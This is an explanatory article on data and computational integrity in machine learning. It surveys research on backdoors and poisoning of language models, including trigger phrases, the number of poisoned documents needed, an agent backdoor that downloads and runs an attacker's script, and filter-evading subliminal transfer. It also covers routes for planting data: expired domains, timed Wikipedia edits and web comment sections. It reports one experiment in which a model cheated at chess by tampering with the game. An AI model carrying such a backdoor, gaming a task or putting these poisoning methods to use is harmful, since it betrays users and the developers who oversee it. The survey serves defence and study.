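# Data Integrity and Computational Integrity in Machine Learning Security

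## What integrity means for a system that learns

Trust in a machine learning system depends on both data integrity and computational integrity. Data integrity means that nobody has altered the system's data without authority and, in a broader sense, that the data are accurate from collection to deletion. Computational integrity means that a reported output is what the declared program produces on the declared input. An attack or an accident can compromise either one while the other holds.

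A machine learning system gets its behaviour from examples. Its developers first collect data, which for a large language model means trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from web pages, books and computer code. A training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. At each step the program takes a batch of examples, measures the error in the model's current answers, works out which way each weight must move to shrink the error, and moves it slightly that way:

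w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t), B(t))

Here B(t) is the batch at step t, L is the error, ∇L is the slope of the error with respect to the weights, and η is the step size. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses general text. Later stages, called post-training, turn the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. Inference means running the finished model on a new input.

Computer security courses teach that a system should have three properties: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and systems stay authentic and uncorrupted) and availability (the system works when people need it). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report, gives an example of an AI threat to each. A thief who copies a model's weights breaks confidentiality, and an attacker who floods a data centre with requests breaks availability. The example for integrity is a backdoor, which is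 behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The report explains that integrity is harder to protect in AI than in ordinary software because tampering with training examples changes the model's weights slightly, and no single weight looks wrong. Tampering with a conventional program changes a line of code, which a security tool can flag.

### Data integrity, narrow and broad

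The cryptographer Bruce Schneier gives data integrity two senses in his 2025 essay *The Age of Integrity* (Schneier on Security). In the narrow sense, it means that nobody tampers with data in storage or in transit. Changing the balances in a bank's database violates it, as does deleting an allergy from a patient's record. In the broad sense, it means that data are correct from collection through every use and transformation until deletion, so honest mistakes violate it too. Schneier also considers a system breached if it cannot guarantee the accuracy of its data, even if no error has occurred yet, just as a website that exposes personal records is breached even if nobody has viewed them. *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* (Schneier on Security) adds completeness and quality to the definition.

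Official definitions differ in the same way. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, collects definitions from several documents. Some require only that every modification be authorised, while another requires preserving "original quality and accuracy".

Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, divides integrity more finely. The glossary reserves "data integrity" for the constancy of data values, meaning that they have not been changed, destroyed or lost without authority or by accident. It uses "correctness integrity" for whether the values are true of the world, and "source integrity" for whether their source deserves trust. The broad definition combines all three, which is a problem because efficient and nearly perfect tools exist for checking constancy, but nothing comparable exists for checking truth.

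### Computational integrity

The second term, computational integrity, comes from cryptographic research on how one party can check another's computation. One party runs a program out of the other's sight, reports the result, and may profit from misreporting it. For example, a taxpayer computes the tax due, or an insurer applies a government-approved formula to a patient's history. The standard claim is that a program P, run on an input x for T steps, yields an output y. The program may also take a private input w, such as the patient's history, which the claimant does not want to reveal. Computational integrity holds when the claim is true.

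The prover makes the claim, and the verifier checks it. The obvious check is to run P again. Checks that require less computation usually use randomness, and their soundness is the guarantee that a false claim passes with at most a small, stated probability.

For a system that learns, two claims of this form matter most:

W = Train(D, s)

y = Infer(W, x)

The first claim is that the declared training program produces the weights W from dataset D and random seed s. The second is that the model with weights W produces the answer y on input x. The weights are the output of the first computation and part of the input to the second. Keeping the stored weights unchanged is a matter of data integrity, while how they got their values is a matter of computational integrity.

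The definition does not require the declared program to be a good one. Schneier on Security's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* (2025) uses a related idea, "processing integrity", which requires that systems transform inputs into outputs correctly, and gives the Ariane 5 rocket as an example of its failure. In 1996 the rocket's software converted a 64-bit velocity value to 16 bits, the number overflowed, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. The processor had executed the software as written, so the flight computer had computational integrity by the cryptographic definition.

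Cryptographers also set the truth of the input aside, as a matter for whoever supplies it. This is why the two properties are independent. A hospital that trains a model to find pneumonia in chest X-rays could end up in any of four positions:

| | Correct computation | Incorrect computation |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound data** | Radiologists have checked the scans and labels, and the training run follows the declared program at every step. | The scans and labels are the same, but a faulty chip returns wrong products during training and raises no error (silent data corruption). |
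| **Bad data** | An attacker has planted scans with false labels (poisoning). The run is exact, and the model learns from the false labels as it does from the true ones. | The false labels are there, and the firm that hosts the model also answers some queries with a cheaper model than it advertises (model substitution). |

Data integrity and computational integrity are logically independent, but in practice a failure of one often causes a failure of the other at a later stage. A multiplication error during training produces wrong weights, which are bad data at inference. A filter for training data is a program, and if its operator does not run it as declared, bad records get through.

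### Two older models

Both definitions judge a system by a standard outside it, an authorisation in one and a declared program in the other. Kenneth Biba had already defined integrity this way in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. He wrote that a subsystem has integrity if people can trust it to follow a well-defined code of behaviour, whether or not the code is a good one.

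Biba's lasting addition is a rule about influence. Every program and every file has an integrity level. Under one of the report's policies, the low-water mark, a program that reads a file drops to the file's level if that is lower than its own:

new level of program = min(level of program, level of file)

The program may write only to files at or below its current level, so information cannot reach a file with a higher level than the one it started in, however many programs pass it along. Biba proves this and acknowledges a drawback. A program's level can only fall, so reading a lower-level file can lock the program out of files it needs, and only a restart restores its access.

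The rule is very restrictive when applied to machine learning. A training program that reads the open web drops to the web's integrity level, and so do the weights it writes, so a model trained on scraped text could never change payroll records. There has to be a legitimate way to raise the integrity level of data. David Clark and David Wilson described one in a 1987 paper modeled on commercial bookkeeping. Only certified procedures may change the protected records. Different people must carry out different parts of a transaction, so that fraud requires collusion, and a log must keep enough detail to reconstruct every operation. A certified procedure may accept untrusted input if it either turns the input into a valid record or rejects it. A filter on training data is meant to do the same, but it isn't certified to work on every possible document.

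The definition of integrity was still unsettled ten years after Biba had offered a model of it. In October 1987, researchers met at Bentley College in Massachusetts to lay a foundation for defining a model of information integrity, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (1989).

### Hashes, signatures, commitments and Merkle trees

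Four cryptographic tools recur in almost every method for protecting data or checking a computation.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. In hexadecimal, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone who keeps the hash of a dataset can hash the dataset again a year later and compare the two to see whether it has changed. Simpler checksums are weaker but catch some accidental changes. Shirey gives the example of a single parity bit, which reveals an odd number of flipped bits but misses an even number. All of these checks detect changes but don't prevent them, which requires access controls.

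If an attacker can replace both a file and its stored hash, comparing the two won't reveal the change. A digital signature makes such tampering detectable. The signer, Alice, holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. She hashes her message, computes a signature from the hash with her private key, and sends the message and the signature to Bob. Bob hashes the message and uses her public key to check that the signature matches the hash. If it does, the holder of Alice's private key signed exactly these bytes.

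A commitment fixes a value now so that its owner can reveal it later. If a company publishes the hash of its training set in March and presents a different set in June, anyone can detect the change because the hashes won't match. If the value is easy to guess, such as a single yes-or-no label, outsiders could discover it by hashing each guess and comparing the result with the published hash. To prevent this, the company attaches a long random number to the value before hashing and reveals both later.

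To check a single document against one hash of an entire dataset, a verifier needs all the other documents. A Merkle tree, invented by the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, removes this requirement. The following example uses four documents, with H as the hash function.

1. Hash each document to get h1, h2, h3 and h4.
2. Hash them in pairs: h12 = H(h1, h2) and h34 = H(h3, h4).
3. Hash the two results into a root, R = H(h12, h34), and publish R as the commitment.

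To prove that document 3 is in the set, the owner provides the document, h4 and h12. The verifier hashes the document to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with R. This proof needs two extra hashes for four documents, and a proof for n documents needs about log₂ n. For a billion documents, that is 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte. Changing even a comma in any document changes R. The same construction works for weights, with blocks of numbers in place of documents. The proof shows that a document is in the set but does not show what else the set contains.

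### Hard cases

Suppose a drug company invents the figures in a trial report, signs the report, and posts it where a web crawler picks it up. The signature is valid, so data integrity is intact in the narrow sense, but in the broad sense it failed when the company invented the figures. In Shirey's terms, which fit this case best, the data have integrity but lack correctness, and someone misjudged the source. Cryptography can do little here beyond showing who is responsible for the report.

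It is harder to say whether a biased dataset that nobody has tampered with lacks integrity. Suppose all the hospital's scans come from one wealthy district. Every file is authentic and every label is right, but the model does badly elsewhere. Schneier on Security counts hiring systems with predictably biased results among integrity failures, and lists an image generator that kept drawing chief executives as white men as a failure of "contextual integrity". That second label is hard to defend, because the essay that uses it explains contextual integrity as the flow of information according to the norms of its setting, and its example is a smart speaker that turns family conversation into advertising profiles. A more basic problem is that completeness means little until someone has said what the data are for, since the hospital's archive is a perfectly good record of one district.

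A cosmic ray that flips a bit can cause different integrity failures depending on where it strikes. If it flips a bit in a stored scan, that is an integrity failure under the broad sense and Shirey's definition, but not under the narrow sense, because no one tampered with the scan. A hash will detect the change. If the ray strikes a processor during a multiplication, the result is wrong even though the stored data are unchanged. This is a failure of computational integrity, which hashing the dataset will not detect.

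A training run carried out exactly as specified has full computational integrity even if the data is poisoned, and a cryptographic proof of the run would be valid. Whether the data has integrity depends on how the poison got in. An intruder who edits the stored dataset violates data integrity in the narrow sense, which covers only unauthorized changes. Someone who posts misleading text on their own web page and waits for a crawler to collect it has changed nothing without permission, so the narrow definition doesn't cover what is probably the easiest way to poison a model.

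Banerjee and Aarne's definition handles that case better. They take AI integrity to mean freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour, and they treat text planted in public code repositories as an attack on it. The planted text counts as secret because the developer did not know what it was for. The word "secret" also applies to a danger they raise about senior executives, who often have authority to override security controls. An executive could use that authority to give a model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance one person's interests. That model might pass a test of authorisation alone, and it falls under the broad definition only if the executive's order counts as an attack.

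In other respects, their definition is narrower than Schneier's. The actors in their threat model are states, insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents, all of which act with a purpose. A bit flipped by a cosmic ray is therefore at most a marginal case for them, while Schneier would count it as a plain integrity failure. The one-district archive also falls outside their definition, because they are concerned with bias that somebody has planted.

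The sharpest disagreement is over prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in an email or a web page, and an AI assistant that reads the text on its user's behalf follows them as though the user had given them. The text arrives exactly as the attacker wrote it. The declared weights produce the output from that input, so a proof of inference would verify. Nobody has modified the model, its training data or the machines it runs on, so the attack falls outside Banerjee and Aarne's definition. Schneier on Security still classes it as an integrity violation, because the model cannot distinguish legitimate data from malicious commands.

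By that account, stickers on a road sign belong in the same category. The National Academies' *Security Risks of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2019) describes a demonstration by the computer scientist Bo Li, in which black and white rectangles on a stop sign led an object detector to report a 45 mph speed limit. The camera recorded the scene accurately, so the digital image was "born" adversarial, in Li's word, rather than altered after capture.

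*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, an October 2025 essay by Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, is named for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. It traces prompt injection to the design of language models, which receive instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, with no mechanism to mark which tokens carry authority. Developers can put delimiters around untrusted text, but attackers can include delimiters in that text.

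Biba's model probably gives the clearest account of what goes wrong. The assistant reads an email, which has low integrity, and then changes something of high integrity, such as a bank balance. MITRE's 1977 list of threats already includes an outside party that changes a subsystem's behaviour by supplying false data. The attack breaches a boundary of authority, because the assistant obeys text that it was permitted to use only as information, even though no record has been altered and there is no arithmetic error. The low-water mark policy would block the attack by removing the assistant's power to change the balance as soon as it opened the message, but the assistant could then no longer do most of what people want from it. Another possible defence is to split the work between a model that reads and a model that acts, though Raghavan and Schneier object that a second model doubles the attack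 surface.

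## How a small amount of poisoned data changes a model

Poisoning changes a model's weights, so its effect remains after the attacker's text is gone, whereas prompt injection changes what a model does only while the text is in its input. The number of planted documents an attacker needs depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn.

### Three kinds of poisoning

An attacker may simply want a worse model. Banerjee and Aarne call this sabotage and think it fairly easy to detect, because it lowers scores on tests that developers already run. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures the damage with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. If ε is the corrupted share of the training tokens, the damage is

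Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1

where P_poisoned and P_clean are the perplexities of the poisoned model and a matching clean model on clean text. Δ roughly follows a power law in ε, so multiplying the share by ten multiplies the damage by a fixed factor. A saboteur probably has to supply more text as the corpus grows.

Poisoning can also shift a model's views. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, added text to public discussions in the pretraining data to make models prefer one of two entities. A clean model with 65 million parameters (weights) preferred the promoted entity 55.3% of the time. Poison amounting to 0.001% of tokens raised this to 58.3%, and 0.1% raised it to 73.9%. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses, then weakened the effect. The smallest model kept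 about 40% of the shift, and models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15%. Banerjee and Aarne expect standard evaluations to catch systematic political bias. A slight preference between two obscure products would be easier to miss, because a tester would have to think to ask about them.

The third aim is to plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish basic backdoors, which need a trigger, from secret loyalties, which would not.

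### Why a backdoor passes ordinary tests

A test reveals a backdoor only if its input contains the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion such sequences, so a tester who tries a million of them at random will almost certainly miss the trigger.

Normal behaviour on all other inputs is part of the attacker's goal. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, write the quantity that an attacker in charge of fine-tuning would minimise as

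L_clean + λ L_backdoor

The first term is the model's error on ordinary examples, the second is its error on triggered ones, and λ sets the strength of the backdoor. Someone who only plants documents on the web can't control this formula but doesn't need to, because the developer's own clean data, which make up nearly all of the corpus, keep the first term low.

### 250 documents

Earlier research on poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which is 260 million tokens in a corpus of 260 billion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough, regardless of the corpus's size.

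The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model saw about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier work had found to make the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data, making eight combinations of model size and data amount. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

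The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose this backdoor because they could measure its effect during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. They had each model continue 300 passages of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Random tokens are hard to predict, so gibberish has a high perplexity. The researchers counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text was visibly degraded at that level.

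With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the share of poison was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model, which was trained on 12 billion tokens. The share fell by a factor of about 22 from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack worked about equally well on both.

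A likely reason is that clean text does little to weaken the backdoor. Ordinary documents don't contain the trigger phrase, so training on a billion more of them doesn't teach the model what should normally follow it. More clean text does help counteract corrupted grammar or a false opinion. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset any dilution of the poisoned data.

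They checked the result with a different backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German. To save computing, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made the attack less efficient, and the researchers suspect this is because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

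The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Here the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. When the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. They fitted a curve to these results, with n for the size of the dataset and β for the number of poisoned examples:

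success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

By this formula, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to reach any given success rate when the dataset is a hundred times larger. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well. The number of examples needed also depends on settings that the attacker may not control. Raising the learning rate (the step size η in the update rule) 16-fold cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

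Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a similar threshold of about 50 examples for models of 1 and 8 billion parameters and datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Their poisoned examples paired harmful requests with a one-word agreement and included no harmful answers. When the trigger appeared, the Llama models went on to give harmful answers, while GPT-3.5 mostly agreed and then stopped.

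Further training on clean data weakens a backdoor, but at very different speeds. In the Pythia experiments of Souly and colleagues, the success rate declined slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. In fine-tuning, when all the poisoned data came at the start, 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate close to zero. Clean training in the Pythia experiments also made the backdoor more precise. Phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes activated it immediately after the poisoning but soon did so only rarely, which would make the backdoor harder to find by accident.

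Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour weakened the backdoor faster. The team simulated safety training with examples that answered German questions in English. About 100 of these cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30%, and longer training brought it almost to zero in Pythia. This is the most important limit on the 250-document result, because Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor in models fresh from pretraining and did not show that it would survive the post-training that turns such a model into a product.

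### A backdoor that survives post-training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a backdoor with a more dangerous behaviour would survive post-training. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text and turned each into an agent that runs commands in a terminal. Post-training used only clean data, starting with imitation of good examples, then training on preferences between pairs of answers, and finally reinforcement learning on terminal tasks with checkable results. The backdoor made the agent issue a command to download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so one memorised command gives lasting control over what happens on the victim's machine.

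The study compared two types of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary string, a file path containing the name "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request without the attacker's help. The file-path trigger worked equally well with paths that were not in the poisoned data.

Hu and colleagues also compared documents that imitated conversations in which the agent ran the command with ordinary prose that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. Prose worked far better. With the ordinary trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model was 92.7% with prose and 3.2% with conversations. They suggest that clean post-training overwrites a pattern of response more easily than it corrects a belief.

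These rates are for the finished agent, with poison making up 0.1% of the corpus, and they count success over 32 attempts. The researchers ran each test prompt 32 times and scored it as a success if the agent issued the command at least once. They argue that this suits a deployed agent, which meets a trigger many times and needs to fail only once. The chance that any single attempt succeeds is much lower:

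| Model size | Ordinary trigger, 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, 32 attempts | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

If each attempt with the rare trigger had an independent 1.8% chance of success, the success rate over 32 attempts would be 1 − 0.982³² ≈ 44%. The measured rate is 10.5%, so the successes must be concentrated in a minority of prompts. About nine in ten prompts never set off the backdoor, and the rest set it off in roughly one attempt in six.

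The average success rate rose with model size for both triggers, but individual runs varied widely. Three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger ended with success rates between 24.4% and 83.5%. Post-training did little to remove the backdoor, and its first stage usually raised the success rate. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model's rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% once the model had learned the format in which agents issue commands.

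Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. As finished agents, they chose the right command name for 67.2% of terminal tasks, compared with 64.6% for a clean agent. They issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger, and clean models never issued it.

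### How far the "near-constant number" extends

Hu and colleagues used far more than 250 poisoned documents in their main experiments, since 0.1% of their corpus is 100 million tokens. Their lowest rate for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger was 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents. That is close to the 420,000 tokens that reliably broke the model's output in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. At this rate, Hu and colleagues' agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of single attempts. These results come from a single training run. Even so, an attack that works once in about 1,400 tries could matter for an agent with millions of users.

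Smaller doses failed, and none of the three model sizes ever issued the command after training on 250 poisoned documents. This is consistent with the earlier result because these documents were much shorter, totalling only about 50,000 tokens, and the behaviour had to survive post-training. The earlier figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple backdoor, measured before post-training.

How many poisoned documents a harder behaviour needs matters less than whether that number grows with the model and its corpus. Hu and colleagues' main experiments do not test this, because all three model sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens. They show that a larger model is easier to poison with the same documents in the same corpus, but not how much a larger corpus would dilute those documents. Some of the additional runs come closer to testing this, because the smaller models had smaller corpora.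 With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, success over 32 attempts was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from one run, and together they fit neither a constant number nor a steadily growing one.

The effect of model size also depends on the attacker's aim. Larger models kept more of Hu and colleagues' backdoor through post-training, but less of the preferences that Graf and colleagues planted. As suggested above for the gibberish backdoor, this may be because instruction tuning constantly trains a model's ordinary judgement, while clean data contain no examples of the right response to the trigger.

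Nobody has published a comparable experiment at the scale of the largest commercial models. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would train on 20 trillion tokens, 77 times as many as the largest model of Souly and colleagues. The 250 documents would make up 0.000002% of the corpus. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models "of any size". The trend up to 13 billion parameters suggests the same, and there is no sign of a limit in the data. But nobody has measured, at any scale, how many poisoned documents it takes to produce a behaviour as complex as inserting subtle flaws suited to each program that an agent edits. Hu and colleagues list such behaviour as an open question, because their backdoor reproduces a fixed string.

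### Poison that is not visible in the examples

Post-training datasets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, so developers can inspect them more closely. But inspection helps only if something in the examples looks wrong, and three lines of research have produced datasets whose harmful content is hard or impossible to see.

The strangest is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

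1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

The numbers carry the preference because the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the transfer depends on a few "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would pick different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training mostly removes the effect. The student usually has to share a base model with the teacher, presumably because the same change to the weights has a different effect in a different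 network.

Number sequences generated by one model can give another model trained on them not only a harmless trait, such as a fondness for cats, but also a backdoor. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then had the teacher generate number sequences that contained neither names nor French, and trained student models on them. The students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none of the others. In this main experiment, the students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to its most likely next tokens, limited to tokens that can occur in a number sequence. These probabilities hold more information than the chosen tokens alone. With only the chosen tokens, the team needed 50 times as much data, and success peaked at 17.0%.

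In another experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on numbers it generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In a letter-counting test with a student from a different model family, nothing transferred.

Nief and colleagues doubt that the channel is dependable. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights W₀ and trains a small correction:

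W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

B and A are narrow matrices, r is their width (the "rank"), and α scales the correction. In one series, a student that should have learned to love wolves named them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. At rank 32, removing the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training cut the figure from 50.4% to 12.9%. Dubiński and colleagues also used LoRA for their students, so their backdoor result does not show that the effect survives when all the weights are trained. Number sequences may pose little risk to a developer who trains all of a model's weights.

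The effect can also occur without text written by a teacher. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained only on its own answers, and a judge model with a hidden preference scored them. The student picked up the preference through the scores. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model.

Phantom Transfer works without a shared base model. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to admire a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to answer everyday requests concisely. They removed every answer that a list of search patterns or an AI judge connected with the target. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching brevity, yet students from other companies' model families still picked up the admiration. After training on data from Google's Gemma 3, with a random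 tenth removed, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of answers to questions about its favourites and the United Kingdom in 50%. Models trained on matching clean data almost never did. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) attributes the difference from earlier experiments to the prompts, which cover a wide range of subjects rather than only numbers.

The strength of the effect is hard to predict. Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of answers but Catholicism, another target, in 12%. Gemma 4 named Reagan in 6% and Catholicism in 38%. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations between styles of wording and famous subjects, but they have not identified the signal. Even filters designed with full knowledge of the attack caught at most 6% of the poisoned examples.

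This attack requires a large share of the dataset to be poisoned. The standard datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and when the researchers diluted them with clean ones, the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, which is also 40% poisoned. Souly and colleagues found the opposite. The difference fits the idea that clean data counteract a general attitude but not a response to a rare trigger. The attack is therefore a more realistic danger from a supplier who provides a whole dataset than from a stranger who slips in a few examples.

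Draganov and colleagues also built a version with a trigger, using a dataset that was half clean. The resulting models favoured Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Mentioning the United States had a similar but weaker effect, so the models had learned a theme rather than an exact phrase.

Inductive backdoors, which Jan Betley and colleagues introduced in 2025, rely on ordinary generalisation. The model learns a rule from individually harmless examples and applies it to cases they don't cover. One of their datasets links the year 2027 to Israeli dishes. The attacker hopes that a model trained on it will also favour Israel in other matters when a prompt gives that year, although the data are only about food. A related dataset lists facts that fit Adolf Hitler, and a model trained on it adopts his persona.

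These datasets are easier to recognise than those of Phantom Transfer, at least if you know what to look for. When Draganov and colleagues gave an AI judge a full description of the attack, it flagged every example in both the food and the Hitler datasets. A simpler filter based on unusually frequent words caught all of the Hitler examples but none of the food examples.

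## How bad data enters a training set

The researchers who ran these poisoning experiments put the bad documents into the datasets themselves. An outside attacker has to find a way to do this, and most earlier work assumed that one existed. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways. Both exploit the time between when people check a web page and when a program copies it.

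### Expired domains and timed edits

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset from then on. The buyer can't change the captions, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 images. Carlini and colleagues simulated the attack on their own copy. After they replaced 1,000 images, a model trained on the data misclassified a chosen picture in the intended way 60% of the time.

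They also checked whether anyone still downloaded these lists. They bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, served no images, and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

The other attack targets Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a malicious edit that is live when the snapshot program reaches the article stays in that snapshot for good, even if an editor reverts it minutes later. The program works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict when it will reach article i:

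t(i) ≈ t₀ + (t′(i) − t′₀)

Here t₀ is when the current snapshot starts, t′₀ is when the previous one started, and t′(i) is when the previous one captured the article. The researchers estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour of the right moment on average, and about 32% of reversions take longer than an hour. They calculated that 6.5% of malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would reach the snapshot. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits, and the calculation leaves out rate limits and bans, which would stop anyone from editing on that scale.

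After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six of the ten image datasets began publishing a SHA-256 hash of each image, and the most popular download program gained an option to check them. Strict checking, however, rejects many images that are still online. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original bytes, partly because websites resize and re-encode their pictures. Three large datasets released after the warning had no hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in the snapshots.

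For language models, the bigger change is the source of the text. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus, while 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Common Crawl distributes the pages themselves, so an attacker who later buys a domain can't alter the copies it already holds. The attacker's text has to be on the page when the crawler visits and then pass the developer's filters.

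### From a comment box to a corpus

HalfLife, the method that Graf and colleagues introduced in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimates how often that happens. It multiplies three probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

The researchers applied it to the comment sections of ordinary websites.

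1. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4%.
2. On stored copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with short questions and answers of their own. A standard program for extracting text from web pages kept 71.9% of them.
3. They ran the extracted pages through the filters used for Dolma 3. Rules about length, repetition and the like passed 28.8% of the pages, a language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained. That leaves 5.5%.

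The result is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the corpus, the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor, would have to try

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

Most of those attempts would fail only because the page has no comment section, and an attacker's software can skip such pages. It would then have to post 250 / (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300 comments, which is not many for a bot.

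Other factors make the attack harder than the estimate suggests. In a separate sample, only about 23% of pages with comment sections let people post without an account. To avoid harming anyone, the researchers posted nothing on live websites, so their estimate doesn't account for spam filters or moderators. They also used pages that Common Crawl had already visited, whereas an attacker can't be sure which pages the next crawl will reach.

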